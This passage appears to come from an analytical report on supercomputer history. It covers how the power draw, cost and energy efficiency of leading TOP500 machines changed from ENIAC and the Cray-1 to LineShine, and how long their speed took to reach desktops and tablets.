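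LineShine also gains less from low precision than El Capitan does. LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast on the mixed-precision test as on Linpack, while El Capitan runs more than nine times as fast as it does on Linpack. JUPITER gets almost the same mixed-precision result as LineShine and draws 15.8 megawatts on Linpack. Using the Linpack power figures again, El Capitan does about three times as much mixed-precision work per joule as LineShine. A design without accelerators therefore uses only a little more energy for 64-bit simulation, but much more for the kind of arithmetic that AI developers use.

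### Why power grew faster before 2013

Power equals performance divided by efficiency, so the rise in the first-ranked machines' power can be split into the effects of changes in each. The table compares ASCI Red in 1999, Tianhe-2 in 2013 and LineShine in 2026.

| | 1999 to 2013 | Per year | 2013 to 2026 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack speed | 14,200-fold | 98% | 65-fold | 38% |
| Energy efficiency | 680-fold | 59% | 27-fold | 29% |
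| System power | 21-fold | 24% | 2.4-fold | 7% |

Efficiency improved only half as fast after 2013 as before, but power still grew more slowly because growth in speed had slowed even more.

If speed had kept growing by 98 percent a year after 2013 while efficiency grew as it actually did, the leading machine of 2026 would have needed about 4,700 megawatts, several times the output of a large power station. If instead efficiency had kept improving at its earlier rate while speed grew as it actually did, a machine as fast as LineShine would have needed less than 3 megawatts, about as much as the Earth Simulator used.

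The contrast depends partly on where the period is split, because Tianhe-2 drew unusually high power for its time. Splitting at Titan, seven months earlier, gives a much milder slowdown, from 19 percent growth a year to 13 percent. The growth after Tianhe-2 also depends on LineShine. On the November 2025 list, before LineShine appeared, the leader drew only 1.7 times as much power as Tianhe-2, a rise of about 4 percent a year.

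Averages over several machines are less affected by such accidents. Benhari and colleagues found in *Green HPC* that the mean electricity use of the highest-ranked systems hardly changed between 2014 and 2018, then doubled by 2022. Their later paper finds that consumption by the top 25 was also nearly flat until 2018, then rose until 2023. So the pause after Tianhe-2 extended beyond the first-ranked machine, and it ended before LineShine.

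### When the leader's power fell

Power fell at six changes of leader, two of them in a row after Tianhe-2, and a later machine always exceeded the old record.

| Change of leader | Power before and after (MW) | Time below the old record | Next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator to Blue Gene/L | 3.20 to 0.36 | November 2004 to November 2009 | Jaguar |
| Jaguar to Tianhe-1A | 6.95 to 4.04 | November 2010 to June 2011 | K |
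| K to Sequoia | 12.66 to 7.89 | June 2012 to June 2013 | Tianhe-2 |
| Tianhe-2 to TaihuLight, then Summit | 17.81 to 15.37, then 9.78 | June 2016 to June 2020 | Fugaku |
| Fugaku to Frontier | 29.90 to 21.1 | June 2022 to June 2026 | LineShine |

The first fall in power was the deepest. When Blue Gene/L took first place in late 2004, it had only a quarter of the processors it would have a year later. If each processor drew as much power as in the larger machine, Blue Gene/L needed about 360 kilowatts, a ninth of the Earth Simulator's power, for twice the speed. After the last fall, power had nearly returned to its earlier peak before LineShine. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) reports a new measurement of El Capitan, which reached 1.809 exaflop/s while drawing 29.69 megawatts. That power is within 1 percent of Fugaku's record, a smaller difference than power measurements can reliably show.

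In these periods, which cover 29 of the 50 lists from June 2002 to November 2026, the first-ranked machine drew less power than an earlier leader. Someone looking at the record in 2005 or 2018 could reasonably have concluded that the largest machines were getting smaller.

Each fall in power followed a large jump in efficiency, usually from a new type of design. Blue Gene/L and Sequoia used simple, slow cores, while Tianhe-1A, Summit and Frontier used GPUs. Of the six machines that set new power records from 2002 on, only Tianhe-2 had accelerators. The Earth Simulator, Jaguar, K, Fugaku and LineShine used CPUs alone. Accelerators were not yet an established choice when NEC built the Earth Simulator, so the evidence for a pattern comes from the later machines. The pattern suggests that some of the peaks reflect which chips a country's designers preferred or could get, as well as how fast a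 machine the country wanted.

The fastest machine doesn't always draw the most power. Aurora never held first place, but it drew 38.7 megawatts on the November 2025 list, 9 more than El Capitan. If we tracked the machine that drew the most power on each list instead of the fastest, the last fall in power would be shorter and LineShine's rise much less abrupt.

### A growth rate that does not fit the list

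Pilz and colleagues, who study supercomputers built for AI, cite growth of 1.45-fold a year in the speed of the top machine from 1994 to 2023, but the TOP500 list shows growth of about 1.72-fold a year. The leader in June 1994, Intel's Paragon, ran at 143 gigaflop/s, and the leader in late 2023, Frontier, ran at 1,194 petaflop/s. At 1.45-fold a year, the top speed would have reached only about 8 petaflop/s by then. From the CM-5 in 1993 to LineShine, growth was 1.70-fold a year.

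The lower number probably goes back to *Green HPC*. Benhari and colleagues give an average doubling time of 1.87 years for Linpack speed, and

2^(1/1.87) = 1.45

Their graph shows both the top machine and the average of the list, and the sentence doesn't make clear which one the doubling time describes. Another of their tables rules out the top machine. The top machine's speed rose 13.2-fold from 2010 to 2014, 4.24-fold from 2014 to 2018 and 7.68-fold from 2018 to 2022. That is 430-fold in twelve years, or 1.66-fold a year. For all 500 machines, the same table implies growth of 1.48-fold a year, so the doubling time was probably an average for the whole list.

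The mistake would greatly distort any account of power. Efficiency also grew about 1.45-fold a year between ASCI Red and LineShine. If speed had grown only that fast, LineShine would draw about as much power as ASCI Red did, instead of 50 times as much.

### How the starting point changes the growth rate

All the growth rates so far are measured from the 1990s or later. Measuring from an earlier year to the same final machine gives very different rates.

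| Starting point | Year | Power (MW) | LineShine's power as a multiple | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, without fans | 1945 | 0.13 | 325 | 7% |
| SAGE site | 1958 | 3 | 14 | 4% |
| One AN/FSQ-7 computer | 1958 | 0.5 | 84 | 7% |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 0.114 | 370 | 13% |
| ASCI Red | 1999 | 0.85 | 50 | 16% |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 3.20 | 13 | 11% |
| Blue Gene/L, first version | 2004 | 0.36 | 118 | 24% |

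LineShine draws about 14 times as much power as a SAGE site did 68 years earlier, but about 370 times as much as a Cray-1 did 50 years earlier. The choice of starting point can therefore support either the claim that leading computers have always used a lot of electricity or the claim that their power use has grown explosively.

The SAGE figure also covers a whole site, while LineShine's 42.2 megawatts exclude its building's cooling plant. A single AN/FSQ-7 is a closer comparison. If the rough estimate of half a megawatt for that machine is right, LineShine draws about 84 times as much power.

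No single growth rate describes the whole history well. The Cray-1 drew about as much power as ENIAC. Power then grew by 9 percent a year until ASCI Red, 24 percent a year from there to Tianhe-2, and 7 percent a year from Tianhe-2 to LineShine. Extending a trend from any one starting point is therefore risky. At the growth rate measured from SAGE, the leader of 2036 would draw about 62 megawatts, and at the rate measured from Blue Gene/L, about 370. Much of the difference arises because SAGE was a high point and Blue Gene/L a low one. Measuring between two record-setting machines avoids this problem. Power grew by 11 percent a year between two such machines, the Earth Simulator and LineShine, and that rate would lead to about 125 megawatts in 2036.

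## What the machines cost, and how spending set their power

Whether any government would run a 125-megawatt machine in 2036 depends partly on how much it is willing to pay for hardware. One simple theory is that national laboratories have a roughly fixed budget for each leading machine and buy as much speed as they can with it, so only changes in technology can raise or lower the machine's electricity use. American contract prices fit this theory fairly well from 1996 to 2018, but not before or after.

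### What a price includes

Prices for the same machine can differ because they cover different things. For ASCI Red, Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) reported a $46 million agreement, while Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer* gives $55 million for the development contract. *Delivering Insight*, an official history of the ASCI programme, says machines like Red and its successors, the two ASCI Blue computers, cost in the low hundreds of millions. Nextgov's *Cray eyes new DOE performance levels* (1996) reported that Cray won a $110 million contract for Blue Mountain, the Los Alamos machine, which fits that range. The range is too high for Red unless it includes Red's later upgrade and other work.

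Some prices include research. The Department of Energy (2019) valued Frontier's contract at more than $600 million for the system and "technology development". El Capitan's price was also $600 million. According to *High-Performance Computing* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Cray received one subcontract of up to $105 million for research and another of up to $523 million to build the machine and three smaller pilot systems. Officials expected to spend about $559 million in all, less than the combined ceiling of $628 million.

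GAO's prices exclude site preparation, which can be expensive. HPCwire's *GAO Assesses National Strategic Computing Initiative Progress* (2021) lists $338 million for Frontier and $480 million for Aurora for the sites and one-off engineering from 2017 to 2020. If none of Frontier's $338 million overlapped with its contract, the machine and its site cost at least $938 million. According to the data-centre magazine DCD, the British weather service signed a $1 billion deal with Microsoft for 60 petaflop/s. That looks more expensive still, but it is for a complete service in which Microsoft also provides the halls, power and cooling.

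Other contracts cover several machines. The Department of Energy (2014) announced $325 million for Summit and Sierra together. Subtracting GAO's figure of $171 million for Sierra leaves $154 million for Summit. That seems too low, because Summit's Linpack speed exceeded even Sierra's theoretical peak. IBM sold ASC Purple and Blue Gene/L together for a reported $290 million, and Jaguar's price was included in a larger contract.

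The table uses the US consumer price index to convert prices to 2019 dollars, because the Frontier and El Capitan contracts date from that year.

| Machine | Year of price | Price ($ million) | Price in 2019 dollars ($ million) | System power (MW) | Watts per $1,000 | Watts per $1,000 in 2019 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | 1961 | 8 | 68 | 0.10 | 13 | 1.5 |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 8 | 36 | 0.114 | 14 | 3.2 |
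| ASCI Red | 1995 | 55 | 92 | 0.85 | 15 | 9.2 |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 121 | 144 | 2.35 | 19 | 16 |
| Titan, upgrade only | 2011 | 97 | 110 | 8.21 | 85 | 74 |
| Trinity | 2016 | 187 | 199 | 7.6 | 41 | 38 |
| Sierra | 2018 | 171 | 174 | 7.4 | 43 | 43 |
| Frontier | 2019 | 600 | 600 | 24.6 | 41 | 41 |
| El Capitan | 2019 | 600 | 600 | 29.7 | 49 | 49 |

Stretch's price of $8 million comes from the Computer History Museum. Bell puts it at $10 million, which would lower the machine's watts per $1,000 to 10. The watts per dollar given for ASCI Red are too high, because the power is for the upgraded machine and the price is for the original. Titan's are also too high, because its price leaves out the cabinets and other equipment that Oak Ridge already owned.

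### Were the budgets fixed?

Blue Mountain's $110 million price is about $179 million in 2019 dollars. Sandia National Laboratories valued the contract for Red Storm, ASCI Red's successor, at about $90 million in 2002, or $128 million in 2019 dollars. Roadrunner, Titan, Trinity and Sierra bring the total to six prices between 1996 and 2018, all from $110 million to $200 million in 2019 dollars. Spending per machine was therefore roughly constant, while peak speed rose about 42,000-fold from Blue Mountain to Sierra.

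It doesn't describe the whole record, though. A Cray-1 cost only about a fifth as much as Sierra, and Frontier and El Capitan each cost more than three times as much as Sierra. GAO notes that El Capitan was expected to cost more than the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) three previous machines combined. NNSA, the part of the Department of Energy that oversees the weapons laboratories, attributed the price to its need for speed. It estimated that a full, detailed simulation of a weapon would take 259 days on Sierra but 16 to 32 on El Capitan.

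The theory works better for the weapons programme as a whole than for single machines. GAO reported in 1999 that ASCI would cost about $5.2 billion from 1996 to 2004. According to *Delivering Insight*, computers accounted for about 15 percent of the programme's funding in its first decade. That suggests about $780 million for computers over nine years, or $87 million a year (roughly $130 million in 2019 dollars).

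The four latest NNSA machines in GAO's report (Trinity, Sierra, Crossroads and El Capitan) cost a total of $1,073 million. That is about $98 million a year over 2013 to 2023, the years after the previous machine, Sequoia, entered service. The estimate is rough because payments don't follow these dates exactly, but it doesn't suggest that NNSA's yearly spending on computers had risen. The agency bought fewer and larger machines. Eight entered service from 1996 to 2005, while GAO lists only seven, including planned ones, for 2006 to 2023. El Capitan could therefore cost far more than its predecessors without a matching rise in the yearly budget.

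The rest of the Department of Energy spent more. From 1994 to 1997 its laboratories acquired 35 supercomputers for about $300 million, according to GAO's *DOE’s Oversight of Supercomputers* (1998). That is about $500 million in 2019 dollars, less than the price of the Frontier supercomputer alone. From 2016 to 2020 the department committed $2.2 billion to exascale computing, though this also paid for research and software.

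Officials could also find extra money when they wanted a machine badly enough. In January 1995 Gil Weigand, who led ASCI, decided to buy ASCI Red before the programme had any funding of its own, and the department started the purchase with $15 million meant for sharing technology with industry. A year later the budget covered only one ASCI Blue computer. Weigand and his superior, Vic Reis, liked two of the proposals and revised the budget to buy both.

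They based their decisions on a performance goal. Livermore scientists had calculated that weapons simulations needed 100 teraflop/s before anyone could tell calculation errors from unknown physics. The programme aimed to reach that speed within ten years, before scientists with experience of real nuclear tests retired. With a fixed goal and deadline, spending has to rise if price-performance improves too slowly. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* found that the programme's cost estimates had "risen substantially".

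### Adding money to the power equation

A machine's performance is its price multiplied by the FLOP/s that each dollar buys. Putting this into the earlier identity for power gives

power = spending × price-performance / energy efficiency

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on a machine that runs at 100 petaflop/s and delivers 20 gigaflop/s per watt, so it draws 5 megawatts. If price-performance then improves tenfold and efficiency fivefold, the laboratory can buy one exaflop/s at 100 gigaflop/s per watt for the same money, and power doubles to 10 megawatts. If price-performance instead improves fourfold and efficiency eightfold, the laboratory gets 400 petaflop/s at 160 gigaflop/s per watt, and power falls to 2.5 megawatts.

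The table below applies the same calculation to real machines, using GAO's figures. El Capitan's power comes from the TOP500 list, and its peak speed of 2.821 exaflop/s comes from The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). Each number is the factor by which a quantity grew, and dollar amounts are nominal.

| | Trinity to Sierra | Sierra to El Capitan |
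|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.91 | 3.5 |
| Peak speed per dollar | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Peak speed per watt | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Power | 0.97 | 4.0 |

From Trinity to Sierra, price-performance improved slightly faster than efficiency, which alone would have raised power by about 6 percent. NNSA spent 9 percent less, however, so power fell by 3 percent. (GAO prints a cost of $1,320 per teraflop/s for Sierra, but its own numbers give about $1,360. Sierra's memory, in the next column, is also 1,320, so this is probably a copying error.)

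From Sierra to El Capitan, performance per dollar again improved slightly more than performance per watt. If Livermore had spent $171 million on El Capitan, as it did on Sierra, the new machine would have drawn about 8.5 megawatts. It drew 29.7 megawatts because the laboratory spent three and a half times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the extra spending accounts for about 90 percent of the increase in power.

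### Watts per dollar since the Cray-1

Watts per dollar equal price-performance (peak speed per dollar) divided by efficiency (peak speed per watt). A Cray-1 used about 14 watts per thousand dollars of its price and El Capitan about 49, a 3.5-fold rise, or about 15-fold in 2019 dollars. Between the two machines, peak speed per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by 52.8 percent a year and peak speed per watt by 44.5 percent. Compounded over 49 years, that difference produced the 15-fold rise.

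Part of the reason is probably that design and small-scale manufacturing made up a larger share of a Cray-1's price, and they added nothing to the power it drew. In later machines, more of the money went into mass-produced chips, which all draw power.

El Capitan draws 260 times as much power as the Cray-1 did. In 2019 dollars, spending rose 17-fold and watts per dollar rose 15-fold, so each accounts for about half of the growth. If the Cray-1 cost $5 million, the low end of its price range, spending accounts for nearly 60 percent. In nominal dollars, spending would account for 78 percent, but much of that is inflation.

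From the Cray-1 to Sierra, the rise in watts per dollar accounted for 62 percent of the growth in power, and extra spending accounted for the rest. After Sierra, extra spending accounted for nearly all of the growth.

The ratio of power to cost has changed little since Trinity, ranging from 38 to 49 watts per thousand 2019 dollars. GAO's figures for Crossroads imply a much higher 130, but its 15 megawatts were a forecast and may include a safety margin. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar stability for AI clusters, with hardware cost rising 1.9-fold a year and power 2.0-fold a year from 2019 to 2025.

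While watts per dollar stay roughly constant, doubling spending also doubles power draw. The Next Platform estimated in 2025 that the largest machine would have had a peak of about 8 exaflop/s if supercomputers had kept to their old growth trend. At El Capitan's price-performance and efficiency, that machine would have cost $1.7 billion and drawn 84 megawatts. The slower growth in speed after 2013 therefore saved governments a great deal of money.

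### How a public laboratory buys a computer

Congress votes money one year at a time, but a leading machine takes several years to develop. The laboratory and the manufacturer agree on a price before anyone knows exactly how the chips will perform, and the laboratory pays in stages. El Capitan's two subcontracts had 105 milestones from 2019 to 2023. By August 2020 NNSA had paid only $11.3 million, for the first ten milestones. It could still cancel the machine in early 2022 if the pilot systems performed badly.

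When a machine's price is settled early, unexpected developments have to change something else, and for El Capitan they changed the speed. NNSA put off some design decisions until after it had signed the contract, then amended it in July 2020 to get much more performance at no extra cost. GAO listed the planned machine at more than 1.5 exaflop/s peak and 29.3 megawatts. The finished machine has nearly twice that minimum speed and draws almost exactly the planned power.

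ASCI Red's contract, by contrast, required Intel to keep delivering hardware if the computer missed its specifications, until the machine met them. Sandia would then have received the promised speed at the agreed price, but from a larger machine that used more electricity.

The purchase price doesn't include electricity, staff, or maintenance, which a laboratory pays for from its operating budget. These costs can exceed the price of the hardware. The Department of Energy spent about $826 million acquiring and operating supercomputers from 1994 to 1997, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999), compared with about $300 million for the 35 machines it acquired in nearly the same period.

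This division gives a laboratory a reason to choose the machine with the most FLOP/s per dollar, even if it is inefficient, because the electricity is paid for later, from another budget. The incentive is limited, though, because electricity is a large enough expense to justify a power limit in the call for bids. At a million dollars per megawatt-year, El Capitan's electricity costs about $30 million a year, or 5 percent of the machine's price, and about 30 percent over six years. But GAO found that the cost estimates NNSA used to compare El Capitan with its alternatives were incomplete, and that the agency had decided to buy a supercomputer before making the comparison.

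Running costs also affect when a laboratory replaces a machine. The eleven retired machines on GAO's list ran for four to nine years, about six on average. ASCI Red lasted longest and still worked reliably at the end. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s ASCI Red, world’s first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned* quotes the reasons for retiring it, which were a desire for newer technology and an end to "significant costs in space, power, and cooling". A site can't always switch off the old machine before starting the new one. NNSA planned to run Sierra alongside El Capitan for a few months, and together they draw about 37 megawatts.

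The laboratory must prepare for this load well before the computer arrives. An executive at Kao Data, a British data-centre company, told DCD that a customer can buy a supercomputer within months but needs two to three years to build a data centre for it. His company rents out such space, so he had an interest in stressing the difficulty. Still, a laboratory must choose its substation and cooling plant early, and that choice limits how much power its machine can draw. Once the plant exists, a later machine can use it too, as Titan used Jaguar's, so the laboratory saves little on construction by choosing a smaller machine.

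Rising power use could also lead laboratories to change the hardware. Around 2000 the weapons laboratories saw that each new ASCI machine needed more space and electricity than the last. According to *Delivering Insight*, they thought they could sustain this growth only in the short term, so they started a programme to explore other designs, which led to Blue Gene/L.

In 2022 Glenn Lockwood, an engineer at the NERSC computing centre, predicted that new buildings would soon become too expensive. He guessed that the 50-to-60-megawatt data centres for exascale machines would be "the last of their kind", and suggested that the Department of Energy could put its computers in commercial data centres instead. He was leaving for Microsoft, which sells this service. The department has kept buying machines, and in November 2025 The Next Platform counted nine new ones planned for Oak Ridge, Argonne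 and Los Alamos. It gave no prices, and said it was unclear how traditional supercomputing centres would be funded even with these machines.

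## How long a leading machine's performance took to reach desks and pockets

A laboratory that can't afford a leading machine can wait for the same speed to get cheaper. The wait depends on how small a machine it wants. A speed that once ranked first on the TOP500 eventually ranks only 500th, and by then a few cabinets at a university can deliver it. The delays for workstations, graphics cards and phones are harder to measure because their makers rarely run the same benchmarks.

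### From first place to 500th

In June 1993 the CM-5 ran Linpack at 59.7 gigaflop/s, while the machine in 500th place managed 0.4. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, found that speeds on the list grew 1.91-fold a year until 2008. At that rate, the entry level needed

log(59.7/0.4) / log(1.91) = 7.7 years

to catch up with the CM-5, which it would have done in early 2001. For later years, the table compares published entry levels with the first leader that was at least as fast.

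| Date of entry level | Entry level (teraflop/s) | First leader at that speed | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| early 2001, estimated | 0.06 | CM-5, June 1993 | 7.7 |
| June 2014 | 133.7 | Blue Gene/L, June 2005 | 9.0 |
| November 2020 | 1,320 | Jaguar, November 2009 | 11.0 |
| November 2025 | 2,570 | Tianhe-1A, November 2010 | 15.0 |
| November 2026 | 2,857 | K, June 2011 | 15.4 |

The lag has doubled since the 1990s. The latest lag is slightly uncertain because the speed of the leading machine rises in jumps. If Tianhe-1A had been 11 percent faster, the lag would be 16 years. The entry levels for 2014 and 2020 come from TOP500 and TOP500 (2020), the one for 2025 from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), and the latest from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026).

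Machines near the bottom of the TOP500 list show how much less power a given level of performance now takes. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, ranked 446th in June 2026. TOP500 lists it at 3.05 petaflop/s and 46 kilowatts, so it is 19 percent faster than Tianhe-1A on about a ninetieth of the power. (Its Green500 efficiency implies 42 kilowatts, perhaps from a separate run.) At 46 kilowatts, KAIROS is 104 times as efficient as Tianhe-1A, which first appeared on the list 15 years before KAIROS did. Efficiency therefore doubled every 2.2 years between the two.

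### Why the entry level rises more slowly

Strohmaier and colleagues found that growth at the bottom of the list slowed to 1.55-fold a year after 2008. They split the growth of new machines without accelerators or vector processors into speed per processor chip and number of chips. Speed per chip kept growing 1.45-fold a year because extra cores made up for stalled clock speeds, but growth in the number of chips per machine fell from 1.29-fold a year to 1.07-fold. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.07 gives 1.55, so the slower growth in the size of the machines people bought explains the whole slowdown.

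The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling and added that some buyers were holding back spending until the exascale programmes produced results. The Dennard scaling explanation fits the chip counts. If a new chip no longer uses less power than the old one, a buyer who wants many more chips needs a larger electricity supply. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, thought there was no definitive cause. The slowdown at the bottom of the list came five years before the 2013 break that Benhari and colleagues found.

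Growth has since slowed much further. From November 2020 to November 2026, the entry level rose only 2.2-fold, or about 14 percent a year. The Next Platform estimated in 2025 that it should have been above 10 petaflop/s "based on trends", which is roughly what the growth rate after 2008 would have produced. At the rate before 2008, it would have reached about 510 petaflop/s by November 2025. A year later, only seven listed machines were that fast.

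According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), TOP500 attributes the record low of 27 new machines in November 2026 to demand from AI companies, which makes memory and other parts hard to get. That is plausible for 2026 but can't explain the whole slowdown, because TOP500 had already reported a then-record low in November 2020, before the AI boom, though during a pandemic.

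The gap between first and last place has also widened. The CM-5 was about 150 times as fast as the 500th-place machine of its time, and LineShine is 770 times as fast as today's. At the pre-2008 growth rate, 500th place would reach LineShine's speed in about 10 years. At 1.55-fold a year it would take 15 years, and at the rate of the past six years it would take 52 years.

### ENIAC on a chip

For ENIAC's fiftieth anniversary in 1996, Jan Van der Spiegel and a group of students at the University of Pennsylvania rebuilt the machine on a single CMOS chip. They kept its basic structure, including its twenty stores for working numbers. The chip measured about 7.4 by 5.3 millimetres and had about 175,000 transistors, nearly ten for each of ENIAC's tubes. ENIAC covered about 4 million times the chip's area, not counting the circuit board and power supply the chip needed.

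Microprocessors had passed ENIAC's 5,000 additions a second by the mid-1970s, about thirty years after the original. The fifty years between ENIAC and the students' 1996 chip are a poor measure of the lag in speed, because the students gave up most of what a chip of that year could do in order to reproduce ENIAC's design.

### Workstations and graphics cards

In the late 1980s, a Californian start-up called Ardent sold a workstation called the Titan (unrelated to the Oak Ridge machine). With four processors, it ran at over 100 megaflop/s, which Bell calls roughly the speed of the Cray-1, by then about a decade old. He says that Ardent sold about 2,000 Titans and that together they did more arithmetic each month than Cray Research's computers. Bell had helped to run Ardent, so he had a stake in the comparison.

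He doesn't name a benchmark for the Ardent's 100 megaflop/s, and the choice affects the comparison. The Cray-1's peak was 160 megaflop/s, but Cleve Moler, who helped write the original Linpack software, gives its 1977 Linpack speed as only 14 megaflop/s in *The LINPACK Benchmark*. If the Ardent's figure was also close to a peak, the workstation was still a little slower than the Cray-1. If the figure was a speed on real programs, the workstation was several times as fast, and other desktop machines may have matched the Cray-1 earlier. A lag of ten to twelve years is therefore a rough estimate.

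The TOP500 offers a more consistent test for ASCI Red's teraflop/s. Oak Ridge's Titan of 2012 ran Linpack at 0.94 teraflop/s per node of one CPU and one GPU, 12 percent short of the 1.07 teraflop/s ASCI Red had reached in June 1997, more than fifteen years earlier. By 2018 Summit reached 5.2 teraflop/s for each GPU and its share of the CPUs, over twice the speed of ASCI Red after its upgrade. A single processor in LineShine runs at about 48 teraflop/s, faster than the whole Earth Simulator. These figures include the losses from connecting thousands of nodes, so one node running alone should be slightly faster.

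Supercomputer chips are expensive, however, and desktop chips have developed differently. In 2013 Nvidia sold gamers a version of Titan's GPU, the GeForce GTX Titan, for $999, with a peak of about 1.3 teraflop/s in FP64. At least on paper, a desktop computer could then match ASCI Red's original speed from about sixteen years earlier. But the cheaper GTX 780 used the same chip with its FP64 speed cut from a third of its 32-bit speed to a twenty-fourth, and later GeForce cards cut the ratio to a sixty-fourth. Games rarely need 64-bit arithmetic, so leaving out the circuits saves space on the chip, but in the GTX 780 Nvidia also restricted circuits it had already made. It charged much more for professional cards without the restriction.

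As a result, the GeForce RTX 4090 of 2022 had about the same FP64 peak as the GTX Titan, although its 32-bit speed was about eighteen times as high. The RTX 5090 of 2025 reaches about 1.6 teraflop/s in FP64, still less than the upgraded ASCI Red ran on Linpack in 1999. AMD was less strict, and its Radeon VII of 2019 reached about 3.4 teraflop/s. But the desktop lag measured on GeForce cards in FP64 has grown by almost a year every year since 2013, mostly because of what Nvidia chose to sell.

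### The Cray-2 and the iPad

In 2011 Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's founders, ran Linpack on Apple's iPad 2. The University of Tennessee's *Small and Powerful* reports that the tablet would match a four-processor Cray-2 from 1985. That is a lag of 26 years. Apple put a slower version of the same chip in a phone later that year, so the lag for phones is about the same.

The result was partly an estimate. According to insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* (2011), the researchers had tested only one of the chip's two cores, and Dongarra expected 1.5 to 1.65 gigaflop/s from both. The University of Tennessee describes the fastest machine of 1985 as having eight processors, but Bell says the Cray-2 had four. If the university is right, the iPad had about half the speed of that year's leader.

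The comparison did use 64-bit arithmetic, but the device's result took expert programming, and an ordinary app would have been slower. Dongarra and Luszczek (2012), in *Anatomy of a Globally Recursive Embedded LINPACK Benchmark*, report that Apple's library of numerical routines didn't work on the device. They measured the chip's memory themselves, wrote a program to generate low-level instructions for it, and chose block sizes to fit its small fast memory.

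WalkingRandomly's *iPad 2 vs Supercomputers* repeats Dongarra's statement that the tablet would have stayed on the TOP500 until 1994. That is about right. The list's entry level was 0.4 gigaflop/s in June 1993 and grew 1.91-fold a year, so the tablet would have dropped off around the middle of 1995.

### The fall in power, price and floor area

Dongarra and Luszczek list the Arm Cortex-A9, the type of processor in the iPad, at 2 gigaflop/s and half a watt. That speed is probably a peak, since Dongarra's estimate for Linpack is about 80 percent of it. They also list small computer boards with this processor for about $200. The table compares such a board with the Cray-1, whose peak speed, price and power are on record.

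| | Cray-1, 1976 | Cortex-A9 board, 2012 | Cray-1 divided by board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (gigaflop/s) | 0.16 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Power (watts) | 114,000 | 0.5, processor only | 228,000 |
| Price ($) | 8 million | 200 | 40,000 |
| Floor area (square metres) | 6.5 | 0.012 | about 540 |

The Cray-1's floor area excludes its cooling plant, and the board's area is for a board of about 10 by 11 centimetres. Adjusting for inflation would make the price ratio about four times as high. Power fell by far more than floor area because the Cray-1 was so densely packed, with over 17 kilowatts per square metre, compared with about 6 for ASCI Red.

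The half watt covers only the processor. If the board with its memory drew 5 watts, the Cray-1 would still have used nearly 23,000 times as much power, and the board was 12.5 times as fast. That would make the board 285,000 times as efficient, so efficiency would have doubled about every two years. For the processor alone, it doubled every 1.7 years.

### How Koomey's trend sets the lag

Those rates are close to the doubling every 1.57 years that Koomey and colleagues found for computers in general. Efficiency improved quickly even before microprocessors, doubling every 1.35 years from 1946 to 1958. Designers of tube computers had good reason to reduce power, because heat made tubes fail and smaller tubes with lower currents switched faster. Manufacturers later shrank transistors mainly to make each one cheaper, but under Dennard scaling each one also used less power. The physicist Richard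 Feynman estimated in 1985 that efficiency could in theory improve by a factor of 10^11. Koomey and colleagues calculate that computers had achieved a factor of 40,000 of this by 2009, which left a possible further improvement of about 2.5 million times.

Since the power for a fixed task halves with each doubling of efficiency, the time until a small machine can do the task is

lag = doubling time × log₂(power of the leader / power of the small machine)

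A workstation can draw about 1 kilowatt from an ordinary socket. The table shows how long it takes before that much power can match a leading machine's speed, if efficiency improves at Koomey's long-run rate or at the slower rate of the Green500's leaders from 2013 to 2023.

| Leader | Power (kW) | Halvings to reach 1 kW | Years at 1.57 per halving | Years at 2.6 per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
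| Cray-1, 1976 | 114 | 6.8 | 11 | 18 |
| ASCI Red, upgraded, 1999 | 850 | 9.7 | 15 | 25 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 42,220 | 15.4 | 24 | 40 |

The formula works well for the Cray-1, since the Ardent workstation appeared about when it predicts. For ASCI Red, its estimate of 15 years is slightly too long. In 2012, 13 years after ASCI Red's upgrade, a computer as efficient as Oak Ridge's Titan would have needed 1.1 kilowatts to match the upgraded machine's speed.

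It gives another reason for longer lags. LineShine draws so much more power than the Cray-1 that the energy used per computation must halve 8.5 more times before a desktop machine can match its speed. Even at Koomey's rate, that adds 13 years. When a laboratory gains speed by building a bigger machine without better chips, smaller machines take longer to match it.

For tablets, the formula gives too early a date. It predicts that a 5-watt device would match the Cray-1's peak in about 1999. The iPad 2 was about ten times as fast as the first iPad of 2010, which puts the earlier tablet at 150 to 165 megaflop/s, almost exactly the Cray-1's peak but 11 years later than predicted. The first iPad's processor had to finish one floating-point operation before starting the next, and most of Apple's customers didn't need the 64-bit arithmetic that the University of Tennessee's researchers did. As with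 graphics cards, efficiency sets the earliest date at which a small machine can match an old leader, but whether anyone builds one depends on the market.

### Does a phone really beat an old supercomputer?

Speed figures don't account for memory. A Cray-2 could have 2 gigabytes, while the iPad 2 had half a gigabyte. Storing a system of n equations in 64-bit arithmetic takes 8n² bytes, so the Cray-2 could hold about 16,000 equations and the iPad at most 8,000. On a problem that filled the Cray-2's memory, the iPad would have had to keep moving data to and from its much slower storage, and would probably have taken longer than the Cray-2.

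Linpack is also "very insensitive" to memory performance, according to Strohmaier and colleagues, so it hides differences in how fast data reaches the processor. The Cray-1 could move 2.56 gigabytes a second, or 16 bytes for every operation at its peak speed. A supercomputer GPU of around 2010 had a peak of 515 gigaflop/s and moved about 140 gigabytes a second, or 0.27 bytes per operation. Its peak speed was over 3,000 times the Cray-1's, but it moved data only 55 times as fast.

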